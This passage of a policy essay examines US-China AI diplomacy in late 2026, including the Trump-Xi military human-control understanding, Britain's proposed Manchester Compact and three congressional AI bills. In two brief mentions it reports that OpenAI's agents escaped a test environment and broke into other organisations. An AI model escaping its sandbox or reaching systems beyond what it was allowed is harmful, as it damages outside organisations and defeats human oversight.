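The name of the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading. Trump now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, so the dialogue could cover only ordinary chatbots and not AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House said both countries had agreed to the new name. But two months later, Xi still used the term "artificial intelligence" in the official Chinese account of the next meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

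Trump and Xi both rebuffed the American technology sector's calls for a slowdown, according to an Al Jazeera report, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who has argued that faster development could reduce the danger of war, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared AI valuable for global competition. She thought this made it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

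Bessent was more hopeful in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. He also spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", which was about as close as the administration came to an appeal to humanity.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 19 November Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation, though reports disagree about which kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on notes from the White House press pool, reports that he opposed any "robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's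 state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

Trump may have been rejecting only global rules, in which case he could still support strict American ones, and might even prefer them because Congress can change them. But he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle SI", which suggests he was rejecting all robust regulation, including American rules. He said this on the day of a meeting about keeping AI under human control, though he presumably meant controlling the industry.

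When the two presidents met that day, Xi again asked for coordination against AI's safety risks. Bessent described the main result on CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that this had nothing to do with competition.

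The agreement would go further than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also the closest either summit came to mutual restraint, because an army that waits for human approval may act more slowly than one that doesn't. But Xinhua's account mentions human control only in general terms, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Someone would have to define a "major" operation and decide whether an officer who approves 500 targets in a minute counts as involved.

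BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal broader than the military understanding. Official accounts and the major news agencies do not confirm this. Xinhua mentions no such guardrails, and Reuters reports only the military understanding, with unspecified "other safeguards". EconoTimes adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the military understanding, and it would be unwise to treat the phrase as evidence of anything more.

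Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. This is a reasonable argument for good defences, and a country with better AI may well find its own weak points first. But a lead offers less protection against American accidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents.

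Trump and Xi could meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend, according to *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (Interfax, 2026). No AI agreement had been announced for the summit by then. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said Washington had cut back the summit's agenda, so any result on AI is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the group.

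### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Burnham made the fullest appeal to humanity in a speech on 30 November 2026, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction, and called on all countries to agree that people must stay in control. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

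The compact would address two of the objections to the Washington agreement. Countries with no AI industry could learn about serious accidents, and someone other than the developer would check the most dangerous systems. But the term "human oversight" is vague enough that a company could keep people nominally in charge while building more powerful AI as fast as possible. The compact would therefore restrain the race only if governments agreed on what oversight requires and let inspectors check compliance.

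Burnham has an easier job than Trump here because his duty to Britons and his responsibility to humanity both give him reason to ask Washington and Beijing for restraint. Britain is not about to win the race, and its citizens are outsiders endangered by the American and Chinese projects. His request may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of what he would do if Britain were ahead.

Britain has something to offer because Parliament could regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. In September a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A decent argument for this order is that a strict British law might only drive research abroad. But if every country waits for the others, none will regulate.

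### Who has given anything up

None of these leaders has clearly given up an AI advantage for safety. Trump has asked China to accept limits on the chips it can buy, and Xi has asked the United States to coordinate. Burnham has asked both to let other people check their work. The incident channel may require Washington and Beijing to reveal a few secrets, and the military agreement could slow them somewhat in a war if they keep it.

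The United States and China have both accepted setbacks in AI for reasons other than safety. Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, which strengthened a rival. Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it wanted to build its own chips, and he thought China was many years behind. If he is right, Xi is accepting slower progress now to depend less on the United States later. These choices show that neither leader thinks his office requires him to put the largest possible AI lead today above everything else. They also make it harder for either to claim that giving up a little speed for safety would be a betrayal.

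The clearest restraint in September 2026 came from companies. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also scaled back development. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. That month, Amodei also warned that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead, so even he saw a limit to how long one side could hold back alone. Citizens did not elect these executives, who can reverse a voluntary slowdown whenever investors lose patience. A president could have used their announcements to ask whether Chinese companies would do the same.

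A defender of Trump could reply that chip restrictions are the right first step because they slow China without making American companies hurry. They also widen the lead that Parrack thinks the United States could use to proceed more cautiously, and Trump or a later president could then use it that way. This is a good argument if somebody intends to do so. Trump has not said that he does, and his speech in Shenzhen suggests that he does not.

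### What Congress could let a president do

The US government can press AI companies, withhold contracts and restrict exports, but a president who wanted to slow the race would have no law designed to make a company develop AI more slowly. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would change this to different degrees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

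| Proposal | Sponsor | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

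AI systems could require approval before release, as medicines do, but unlike a drug in storage, an AI system can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations from a test environment, so a check at release could come too late. Evaluators inside the companies would have a better chance of noticing trouble during training.

The power to limit the growth of capabilities would matter most for diplomacy. If Trump offered Xi a mutual slowdown today, Xi could reasonably ask how he would make American companies comply. Under the SAFE AI Act, a president could answer with a legal order and reports from officials who worked in the laboratories. Each country would still want its own evidence that the other was complying, but an offer the president could enforce at home would be more credible than a promise made on behalf of private firms.

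The law would allow a president to impose limits but not require it, so a president who thought racing was a duty could leave the power unused. The government could no longer excuse inaction by saying that private companies are in charge. Supporters of racing reasonably worry that a president might slow American companies while China sped up, or use the limits to punish firms that had displeased the White House. Congress could reduce both dangers by requiring published reasons and court review.

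Trump is unlikely to be the president who uses the SAFE AI Act's powers. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Even if he signed it that month, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, around July 2028, when he would have about six months left in office. Candidates to succeed him will therefore have to say how they would use those powers.

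### What leaders may believe in private

Leaders choose their words for an audience. Trump was speaking to voters, investors and Xi at the same time. A president who privately feared superintelligence might still say that America was winning, to avoid looking weak before a negotiation. Xi might talk about humanity in public while telling officials to catch up whatever the consequences. Official accounts are even less revealing than speeches because each government decides what to include.

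Leaders' actions are better evidence than their statements, though their motives can be just as hard to determine. The new chip restrictions came during a spying scandal involving Nvidia, in which Beijing denied the allegations. Commerce officials may have been following a long-term plan to slow China, responding to embarrassing headlines, or both.

Outsiders also rarely learn what information and advice reach leaders. Vance told Douthat that he had read a well-known scenario in which AI escapes human control. The public does not know whether intelligence agencies have given Trump an estimate of that danger, or how far behind they think China is. When Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, Americans did not hear about his scientific advisers' objections because their report was secret.

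Until the advice to Trump and Xi becomes public, nobody outside their governments can judge whether either has met a trustee's duty of care.
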